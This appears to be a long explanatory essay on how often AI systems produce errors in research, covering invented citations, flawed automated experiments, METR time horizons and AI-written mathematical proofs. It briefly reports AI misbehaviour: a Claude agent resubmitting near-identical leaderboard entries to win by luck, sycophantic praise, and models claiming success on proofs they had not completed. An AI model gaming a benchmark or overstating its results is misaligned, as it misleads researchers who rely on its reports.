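While a benchmark tracks one kind of error, Queen and Zou (2026) revisited 50 widely cited findings about language models in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They repeated each experiment on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to the size of the effect. They classed a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026, even if a few models still showed it.

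By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had grown stronger. The expired findings were mostly failures of capability, such as miscounting letters, doing arithmetic badly in unusual number bases and overlooking facts in the middle of a long document. Hallucinations in specialised subjects and invented names of software packages had weakened but not disappeared. This roughly fits Kalai and colleagues' account, since reasoning helps with counting but does much less for obscure facts that rarely or never appear in a model's training data.

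The three effects that had grown were uneven choices when a model is asked for random numbers, AI judges' preference for their own work, and praise that follows the user's preference. The last is a form of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, and it could make a model a poor critic of a researcher's favourite idea. But sycophancy as a whole had not grown. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user challenges it.

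*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a separate experiment, also found no general increase. It put questions about people's decisions to 102 models from 17 companies and counted the considerations each gave for and against the option the person was already leaning towards. On average, every model gave more support than opposition, but newer models were no more one-sided than older ones. The two studies measured different things, so one kind of flattery may have increased while this one stayed the same, but greater capability did not remove the problem in either study.

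Queen and Zou's result supports the expectation that slop will diminish, but each of the 50 findings on their list described behaviour that somebody had already measured and published. Developers could read about these faults and train against them, and many of the faults drew attention because a model of the time was unusually bad at something. The list could not include faults that first appeared in 2026 or that nobody has yet noticed. The study therefore shows that known faults tend to fade, but not whether new ones are replacing them.

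Published error rates go out of date quickly. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of an April 2026 article which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain kinds of exam question, but which had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Invented references

Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and they have become much rarer in the newest models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of its references were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, invented references were rare, though some models still produced them. Turner describes the rate of invented references in the leading models as at or approaching zero.

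The decline has been uneven. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's Centre for Information Technology Policy, describes an experiment on eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. The researchers gave each model the same roughly 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but later models did not keep improving, and GPT-5.1 still invented 6.57% of its citations. GPT-5.1 is older than the models that did well in Queen and Zou's test, and legal drafting may be harder than writing a short literature review.

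Meanwhile, invented references became more common in the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched for each title in large bibliographic databases, then looked for the missing ones on Google Scholar. Some real references always fail to match, because they contain formatting errors or no database lists the work, so the researchers counted only the failures above the rate found before language models became widespread.

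The excess began to appear in 2023 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 it had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. Papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references, though the method cannot prove that a language model wrote any particular reference.

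The increase is too widespread to be explained by a few fraudulent papers full of fake sources. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.1 points. Biomedicine shows the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere found that the rate of fabricated references in biomedical papers had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that the vast majority of the papers identified in such an audit had only one or two. Fortune also describes a catalogue of 1,459 legal decisions that involve inaccurate AI-generated material. Its compiler was adding about five cases a day, up from two or three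 a month a year earlier.

These increases could occur even as models improve, because people may take many more references from AI while a smaller share of them are false. Many authors also use free or outdated models, and a paper can take a year to appear in a journal. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, before the release of any of the models that now invent almost nothing, so the count may already have begun to fall.

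Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv got past the moderators, although anyone can expose a fake reference by searching for its title. The moderators had not set out to check references, but the papers they rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones, presumably because careless references go with other faults. Of the invented references in a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% were still there in the journal versions that appeared in PubMed Central.

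The catch rate was low here because few people looked, so a low rate does not always mean that errors have become subtle. A simple automatic check before publication would catch most of these references, whichever model wrote them.

### From recall to research

A long document can contain errors even when the error rate per fact is very low. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a whole biography as an error if it contains any falsehood. If a text contains 50 factual statements and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, the text has about a 39% chance of containing at least one falsehood. At 0.1% per statement, the chance is about 5%. Better recall therefore matters a lot for research, which builds on many facts at once, and the models of late 2026 should produce fewer papers with a false premise or a fictitious source.

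The remaining citation errors are harder to count. Zhao and colleagues tested only whether a title exists, so a real article cited for a claim it does not support would pass. They also found signs that, in papers with at least one invented reference, the genuine references were more often to already prominent authors than the references in similar papers were. Each of these genuine references would pass a check for existence, but together they may give a slanted picture of a field.

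Abstention, which accounts for much of the improvement on factual questions, is also less useful in research. If a model can't recall someone's birthday, "I don't know" is a good answer. But open research questions have no known answers, and a model that abstained on all of them would avoid slop only by producing no research. Artificial Analysis similarly says that a model should never make up factual information, but that an attempt that might fail is useful in other work, such as writing new software. A researcher needs both the attempt and an honest estimate of how likely it is to be right. Tests of recall do not measure whether a model can give such an estimate for a new argument.

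The theory is also limited by how it defines errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. This definition works for recall, but it would class a genuine discovery as a hallucination. The 2025 paper instead divides statements into valid ones and errors, which avoids the problem in principle but does not explain how to tell them apart when the statement is new.

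The mistake in Steve Hsu's physics paper was a flaw in reasoning, not a misremembered fact, so a model that never hallucinates could still have made it.

Some newer tests check finished work for false statements. Artificial Analysis runs one with the legal software company Harvey, in which graders compare everything an agent produces for 120 legal tasks with the documents it received. Work that contains a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This rule removes the reward for bluffing, but graders can apply it only because they have the source documents. For the new part of a research paper, the nearest equivalent is to repeat the experiment or check the proof.

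## Errors in experiments and papers produced by AI

Repeating an experiment takes far longer than looking up a fact, and it doesn't expose every fault. A team that repeats a badly designed study will get the same misleading result. To find the fault, a reader has to check each stage of the study: the idea, code, experiment, analysis and write-up.

A researcher may mistake an old idea for a new one. A bug in the code may also leave the program running with the wrong settings and produce numbers that look normal. Bugs that stop the program do little harm because everyone can see them.

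Experiments in machine learning have two well-known pitfalls. One is test data leakage, in which information from the test set gets into training. Suppose a hospital has several scans of each patient, and a researcher divides the scans at random into a training set and a test set. Many patients will have scans in both, so a model can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. The other pitfall is a weak baseline, which makes a comparison unfair. For example, a researcher might tune a new method for weeks but run the old one with its default settings.

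Selective reporting is an error of analysis. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% significance level still has a one-in-twenty chance of a positive result, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A paper can report the positive result and omit the other nine without making a false statement. The Claude agent that kept sending near-identical submissions to a leaderboard was likewise exploiting the fact that repeated attempts raise the chance of a good score by luck. Finally, an unsupported conclusion is an error in the write-up. It claims more than the results show, such as a general improvement based on one dataset.

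In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four faults in two open-source systems that carry out research from idea to paper. The faults were poor choice of benchmark, leaked data, misuse of metrics, and picking results after seeing them. They designed a controlled experiment to isolate each fault and found several of them, with varying severity. They also found that a run's code and logs exposed the faults far better than the finished paper did. The share of faults caught therefore depends on what the checker can see, even if the checker and the model stay the same.

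### The audit of Sakana's AI Scientist

In autumn 2024 Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, announced the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate the entire research process for about $15 a paper. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, and gave it a working program that predicts film ratings, one dataset and two starting ideas.

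The system added ten ideas and classified all twelve as new. One of them was micro-batching, a well-known technique for training a model on small groups of data at a time. The system checked novelty by searching a database of papers for keywords, and Beel and colleagues think it was matching words without understanding what it found.

Five of the twelve experiments never ran because the AI Scientist could not fix its own coding errors. One of the seven that ran concerned e-fold cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation tests a model by dividing the data into k parts and holding back each part in turn, and the newer e-fold variant saves energy by adjusting the number of parts. The AI Scientist planned to try two, three, four and five parts, but its code used two throughout. It also failed to rerun the ordinary method for comparison. Together, these errors made the variant look more accurate,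 which the evaluators say is impossible because the variant can save energy but cannot perform better.

Another manuscript presented an algorithm as energy-efficient, although training time fell only from 116 seconds to 115 and memory use increased. The manuscript did not address whether the one-second difference could be due to chance. Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults, such as missing figures or a placeholder that read "Conclusions Here".

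The AI Scientist also reviews papers, and it recommended rejecting all seven of its own. But its reviews missed the serious flaws and criticized things like the use of a single dataset, which was all the evaluators had given it. It also rejected nine of ten papers by people, including four that human reviewers had accepted, so its rejection of its own papers is weak evidence that it can recognize bad work.

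This test covered only one topic and one dataset, and the system is now long out of date. Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to the work of a student rushing to meet a deadline, and thought they might pass as coursework if the instructor did not look closely at the code. They considered the faults technical and thought later systems would probably overcome them.

Not all of the failures were slop. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), a study in which agents try to discover the laws of invented universes, separates completed answers that are scientifically wrong from runs that break down before producing an answer and from answers that the grading software cannot read. Only the scientifically wrong answers are evidence about an agent's scientific reasoning. By this standard, the AI Scientist's five failed experiments misled nobody, because they crashed instead of producing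 findings.

Improvements in a model's programming can therefore increase the amount of slop for a while. If a stronger model had fixed the five crashed experiments and changed nothing else, the system would have written twelve manuscripts instead of seven. At the same error rate, about seven manuscripts would have contained wrong or invented numbers, instead of four.

### What newer models get wrong

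Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes frontier models that can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some human supervision. It also mentions users of Claude Opus 4.5 who spotted glaring problems that the model had not flagged but identified at once when asked. GPT-5.1 and its rivals behaved in much the same way with Steve Hsu's physics paper. In such cases the model can recognise the error but doesn't look for it. Asking directly takes little effort, but someone must already suspect a problem.

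METR's tests of unreleased or newly released models show a similar gap between carrying out a task and judging what matters in it. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poorly which information to put first and which measures of success to focus on. Using the wrong measure can lead to a false conclusion even when the experiment runs correctly.

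Claude Mythos 5.2 improved on its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, most clearly on tasks where success is easy to check. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step up on these tasks, mainly because of its performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR's evaluators were uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

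Other tasks required more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. A useless design is not necessarily wrong, so not all of these failures are slop. Kinniment and colleagues found that models had also improved on hard-to-score tasks, though from a lower level.

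Newer agents can also get the right answer without analysing the data. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined a benchmark of 193 questions about biological data and found that only 22 could be answered by applying a standard statistic to the data supplied. For four of those 22, the original data did not support the official answer. An agent that scores well on the other questions may be recalling a published result or guessing well. To find out, the researchers tested five recent Claude and GPT models without the data, and also on problems where they could edit the data so that the answer should change by a known amount.

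As a related precaution, *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* checks separately whether a proposed law predicts correctly and whether it describes the right mechanism. A law can predict correctly while describing the wrong mechanism, and a paper built on it would then generalise wrongly to new cases. The position paper *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) is about AI scientists defending general claims that their own data contradict.

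### METR's time horizons

None of these audits applies the same test to many generations of models. The closest is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so the 27-fold increase is approximate.

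To see how such an increase affects errors, suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. If its horizon is h hours, its chance of completing a task that takes a human t hours is 2^(−t/h).

| Length of task | Failure rate with a 1-hour horizon | Failure rate with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 2.5% |
| 8 hours | 99.6% | 19% |
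| 27 hours | nearly 100% | 50% |

The newer model rarely fails on one-hour tasks, but at the limit of its ability it fails as often as the older model did at its own limit, and each failure wastes or corrupts far more work. If a user needs a 99% success rate, the longest suitable task is h × log₂(1/0.99), or 1.45% of h, where h is the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. That is 52 seconds for the older model and about 23 minutes for the newer one.

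METR's own figures suggest that even this is too optimistic. If a model's chance of failure per hour were constant, its 80% horizon (the length of task it completes four times in five) would be about a third of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's estimate was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's first estimates in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, rather than the 4 hours 40 minutes that a constant chance of failure would imply.

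If a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours had the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons as either of these models, its 80% horizon would be between two and five hours, not nearly nine. On the kind of curve METR uses, it would fail on 6% to 15% of one-hour tasks instead of 2.5%. That is much lower than 50%, but it would still leave many errors in the short tasks that make up a research project.

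The assumption that AI models make errors at random, at the same rate in every hour of a task, is false. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A short task can evidently include something a model can't do, and a long one can be easy for it throughout. Running the model again would help only with the mixed group.

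METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Its researchers expect the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed similar trends. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, however, the 50% horizon grew about sixfold and the 80% horizon only two-and-a-half-fold. This comparison of two models is inconclusive, because the estimates are imprecise and METR revised its tasks in between, but it is a reason not to assume that horizons at high reliability grow as fast as the 50% horizon.

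### Why the measurements are becoming less certain

Estimates for the newest models have become much less precise as they have begun to solve nearly all the available tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a central estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March already thought that forecast much too conservative.

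Part of the uncertainty comes from the human completion times used for comparison. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had completed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the times for the rest were estimates. More measurements would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. It adds that the cost keeps rising as models improve, because only longer tasks can still challenge them.

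Statistical choices also matter more for recent models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, whereas a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate, including the 27 hours.

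A steady trend in time horizons need not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Difficulty rises steadily with length only outside that range. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

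### Benchmarks and real research

METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while ordinary research depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a finished model). Under the constant-failure assumption, a model with a 27-hour horizon would fail about 7% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents failed to complete 54% of tasks of roughly that length on their own.

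*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the same comparison for 80% reliability. The horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. These ratios depend on converting a general index of AI capability into hours on METR's scale. Naam considers the objections that the index may be unsuitable and that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. These problems could explain part of the difference, but they would leave much of a 33-fold gap unexplained.

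A failure on a real task isn't always slop, because the agent may stop with an error message or ask for help. Published success rates don't show how often an agent instead handed in work that looked complete, which is the figure that matters most to anyone relying on the result.

There is also evidence against the idea that errors only move to harder tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work and that the agents were succeeding more often. If models had merely kept up with the difficulty of their tasks, their success rate would have stayed the same. However, OpenAI's researchers still judge which results are worth pursuing, so they partly decide what counts as success.

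### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of easy questions such as primary-school arithmetic and simple logic puzzles. A model answers each question many times and gets credit only if it is right every time. Humanity's Last Exam, an older benchmark, tests models on extremely hard questions, asked once each.

Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right every time on 92.4% of the families of easy questions. When one correct answer in several attempts was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. The leading models can therefore answer nearly all of the questions, but even the best one gave at least one wrong answer in about one family in thirteen.

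The error rate per attempt may be very low. For instance, if a family took ten attempts, and errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, a model that was wrong on 0.8% of attempts would fail on about 7.7% of families. Under the same assumptions, taking the majority answer from three attempts would cut the error rate from 0.8% to about 0.02%. The Qwen3 experiment gave a less favourable picture, because larger models tended to repeat their mistakes on easy questions.

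A research project involves hundreds of easy steps, such as copying a number into a table or choosing the right column of a spreadsheet. Few people would think to run each one three times, and a single mistake can change a result.

### Which errors have fallen

Failures have fallen most clearly on short, well-specified programming tasks. A model of late 2026 should be able to fix the kind of bugs that stopped five of the AI Scientist's twelve experiments. The same improvement should have reduced errors like the one in the cross-validation study, where a program ran with the wrong settings, though METR's tests measure programming and not the accuracy of papers. Placeholder headings and invented figures should also be rarer, because software can compare a manuscript with the output of the experiment.

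In early 2025, jobs that take an expert an afternoon were far beyond AI models. Models can now often complete well-defined jobs of that length, and their failure rate reaches 50% only on jobs that take an expert a day or more. Failures on these longer jobs are harder to trace because a wrong choice in the first hour can affect everything that follows.

Poor choices about what to measure, what to compare it with and how much to conclude are probably the errors that have declined least as models have improved. Mythos 5 solved programming tasks that no earlier public model could, but still picked poor measures of success on an open-ended task. An expert has to judge whether the experiment answers the question, because rerunning the code does not expose this kind of mistake. The expert also needs the code and logs to see what the agent tried before it settled on the result in the paper.

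## Flawed proofs and overclaimed results in AI mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether better models stop producing slop, because a proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it. One wrong step can invalidate the whole proof, but a wrong proof can still read as well as a right one. In June 2026 an international group of mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration on AI, and according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the first risk it lists is that a convincing proof may hide an almost invisible error.

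### How a proof goes wrong

As an example, here is an attempt to prove that √12 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it:

> Suppose that √12 = a/b, where a and b have no common factor. Squaring gives a² = 12b². So 12 divides a², and therefore 12 divides a. Write a = 12k. Then 144k² = 12b², which simplifies to b² = 12k², so 12 divides b in the same way. Now a and b have the common factor 12, which is a contradiction. Hence √12 is irrational.

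The algebra is right and the conclusion is true, but the proof fails at "therefore 12 divides a". If a is 6, 12 divides a² = 36 but does not divide 6. The step looks familiar because the rule does hold for prime numbers, and the usual proof that √2 is irrational relies on it. With 4 in place of 12, the same argument would prove that √4 is irrational, although √4 is 2. Using the prime factor 3 instead fixes the proof. Since 3 divides a², it divides a, and writing a = 3m gives 3m² = 4b², so 3 divides b as well.

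The bad step is a false lemma, a smaller result that the proof uses to reach the main one. False lemmas are easy to miss when they are true in the case readers know best. An AI system made a similar mistake in June 2026 on a research problem in combinatorics. It needed a general fact but cited a paper that proves only a special case. Experts thought the general fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

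The problem came from First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten such problems to four systems and received 39 solutions. Expert referees, who did not know which system had written each solution, passed 17, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19.

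Two of the rejected solutions, both to a probability problem, relied on lemmas that do not appear in the works they cited. The referees found a counterexample to one of these lemmas, and even a slightly weaker version of another would settle a form of an open conjecture. On a geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT, one system proved a different, weaker theorem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer immediately from a theorem that was essentially the one it had to prove. It attributed this theorem to an earlier paper by Guth, which does not contain it.

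Other faults were less blatant. One system divided a problem into cases, solved an easy one, and used an unjustified claim to conclude that it had solved the rest. In a problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro needed a property to hold everywhere, but the result it cited guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions with probability zero. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding this error.

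The referees often found that the solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". This makes spot checks unreliable, because a reader who picks a few steps at random will mostly find sound ones.

Not every failed solution was slop, however. At least four said they were incomplete, and one of these made real progress on Guth's problem.

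### From olympiad problems to research problems

The systems in that test were already far better than those of the previous year. In March 2025, Petrov and colleagues began testing reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). Models were doing well in competitions that require only a final number, but here experts graded the full proofs. The first models averaged less than 5% of the marks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, added soon afterwards, earned about 25%. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models consistently claimed to have succeeded.

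By July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and researchers moved on to harder tests. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five new but fairly easy conjectures in combinatorial optimisation. It produced nearly correct proofs for three, and for one of those it found a valid bound that refuted what they had expected. It failed on a problem that required combining ideas from two papers. On the hardest problem, it proposed a sensible algorithm but could not analyse it correctly.

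*BrokenMath* (2025) altered competition problems so that the statements became false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 did best, but still "proved" the false statement 29% of the time. This matters for research because a mathematician who asks for a proof of a conjecture does not know whether it is true. There are signs of improvement. One of the First Proof problems in June 2026 concerned a false statement, and all four systems found a counterexample.

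First Proof provides the best record of progress since then. For its first round, in February 2026, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) published ten questions and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that after hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of the model's proofs were likely correct, but that one it had been confident about was wrong.

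In June the referees passed five of the ten solutions by OpenAI's public model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. In October its successor, GPT-6 Astra, correctly solved seven of ten new problems, according to First Proof (2026), and the whole run cost $36, down from $117. The new problems may have been harder, since the human solutions could be up to 12 pages, up from eight.

A rise from five to seven could easily be luck, since a model with an even chance on each problem would solve seven or more of ten about 17% of the time. But the other results also suggest improvement. ProofCouncil, a program that calls several models many times and checks their work, solved nine of the October problems at a cost of $1,888. Each of the ten October problems was solved by at least one system, whereas three of the ten June problems went unsolved. Error rates therefore fell even though the organisers chose new research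 problems each time. Pessimists would expect the least improvement in this kind of comparison on frontier tasks.

The October test also deducted marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems and solved three of the other five. Siege submitted two failed proofs, while GPT-6 Astra submitted three. But 40% of Siege's submissions failed, compared with 30% of Astra's, so Siege was not clearly better at telling its good proofs from its bad ones. With so few problems, the difference between the percentages means little.

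### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's October 2026 release was far larger than any of these tests. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its internal model about 4,000 problems. The 722 manuscripts presented solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 of the problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

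The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the next day make up about 0.4% of the release. This figure is a minimum for the share of manuscripts that were wrong, not the model's error rate, because it counts only the errors that people found in a single day, when nobody could have read more than a small part of the collection. OpenAI warned in its notes that results without Lean code might contain errors, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

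All three withdrawn papers were among the roughly 400 without Lean code. If readers had carefully checked a tenth of those 400 by then, and that tenth was typical of the rest, about 30 of the 400 (7.5%) would be bad. Nobody knows what share readers had checked, and they probably started with the most famous problems, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

A single sign error led to all three withdrawals because the papers were linked. Other papers in the release also depend on one another. The model's answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) described both as unconfirmed four days after the release. If either proof failed, the more famous Hilbert result would lose its support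 too.

The figure also doesn't measure how often the model makes mistakes before any checking. OpenAI published no result for about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems. The model may have produced wrong proofs that the company's checks rejected, which would mean a high error rate and effective checks. Or it may have produced no proof at all, which would mean it can detect its own failures.

By 10 October, Leech and his co-authors had counted 14 further papers that needed repairs. With the three withdrawals, that makes 17 papers, or 2.4% of the release, though a repaired proof may have had only a small gap. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. On 12 November the number of withdrawals was still three, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from a project that promotes Lean among mathematicians. Five weeks without another withdrawal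 is mildly reassuring, but many ordinary papers take longer than that to referee.

Human mathematicians make such errors as well, and journals often miss them. In *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, Zheng (2026) found 11 defects that affected the proof in a computer-assisted paper published in *Communications in Mathematical Physics* in 2025. The theorem may still be true, but the published calculations don't prove it. Zheng used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help find the defects, so AI progress helps people check old proofs as well as produce more new ones.

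### What Lean settles

To use Lean, a mathematician or an AI model writes out a theorem and its proof in full detail. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A user can leave a gap by writing the word "sorry" in place of a proof, but these placeholders are easy to search for. Lean would reject the flawed argument about √12 at the words "therefore 12 divides a", because that step is false and has no proof.

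Lean's kernel catches close to 100% of invalid steps, but it is itself a program and can have bugs. As Xena mentions, Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let it accept an invalid proof, and it may have others. Still, if a model submitted a thousand bad proofs for every good one, almost certainly only the good one would pass. Subtler errors would be no more likely to pass, because the kernel's check does not depend on how a proof reads. This is the strongest case for the view that the future of slop depends on how easily people can check the work, though most fuzzy tasks have no such checker.

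Until recently, this certainty took too much work for most research. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) starts from an old rule of thumb that translating one page of an undergraduate textbook into a formal proof takes 40 hours. If a research page takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, would have needed 132,800 hours of human work. OpenAI formalised and checked its proof in 17 hours. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can now check their own papers this way.

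### What Lean leaves open

Lean proves the statement that someone typed in, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. Xena's post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when a = b = c = 0. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement but would reject any proof of it.

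A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is therefore more dangerous than one that makes it false, which tends to be noticed because the proof never goes through. *ProofVMM* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing Lean proofs, points out that Lean gives functions default values where ordinary mathematics leaves them undefined. For example, 1/0 equals 0 in Lean, so one can prove that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0 by choosing x = 0. The proof is valid in Lean, but the theorem is false in ordinary mathematics.

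Errors in formal statements are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that a public collection of 3,604 formal conjectures had received 511 corrections by October 2026. For the paper's own dataset, researchers translated 50 theorems from the journal by hand and reviewed the translations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the models found that the published theorem was false as written, mostly because it omitted a trivial assumption. Nobody has found another mistake in the translations since the dataset became public, which suggests that AI can reduce errors in statements as well as in proofs.

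Some formal statements are short enough for an expert to check in minutes. One of the most important results in OpenAI's release narrows the region where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, and the positions of those zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully.

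Others are enormous. To state the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, the firm Axiom needed about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI had written. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them, and considered the proof by Axiom's system the best evidence that the statement was right. If one group on the list had the wrong definition, the real group would probably be missing, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But the theorem could still be proved if a definition let extra groups onto the list.

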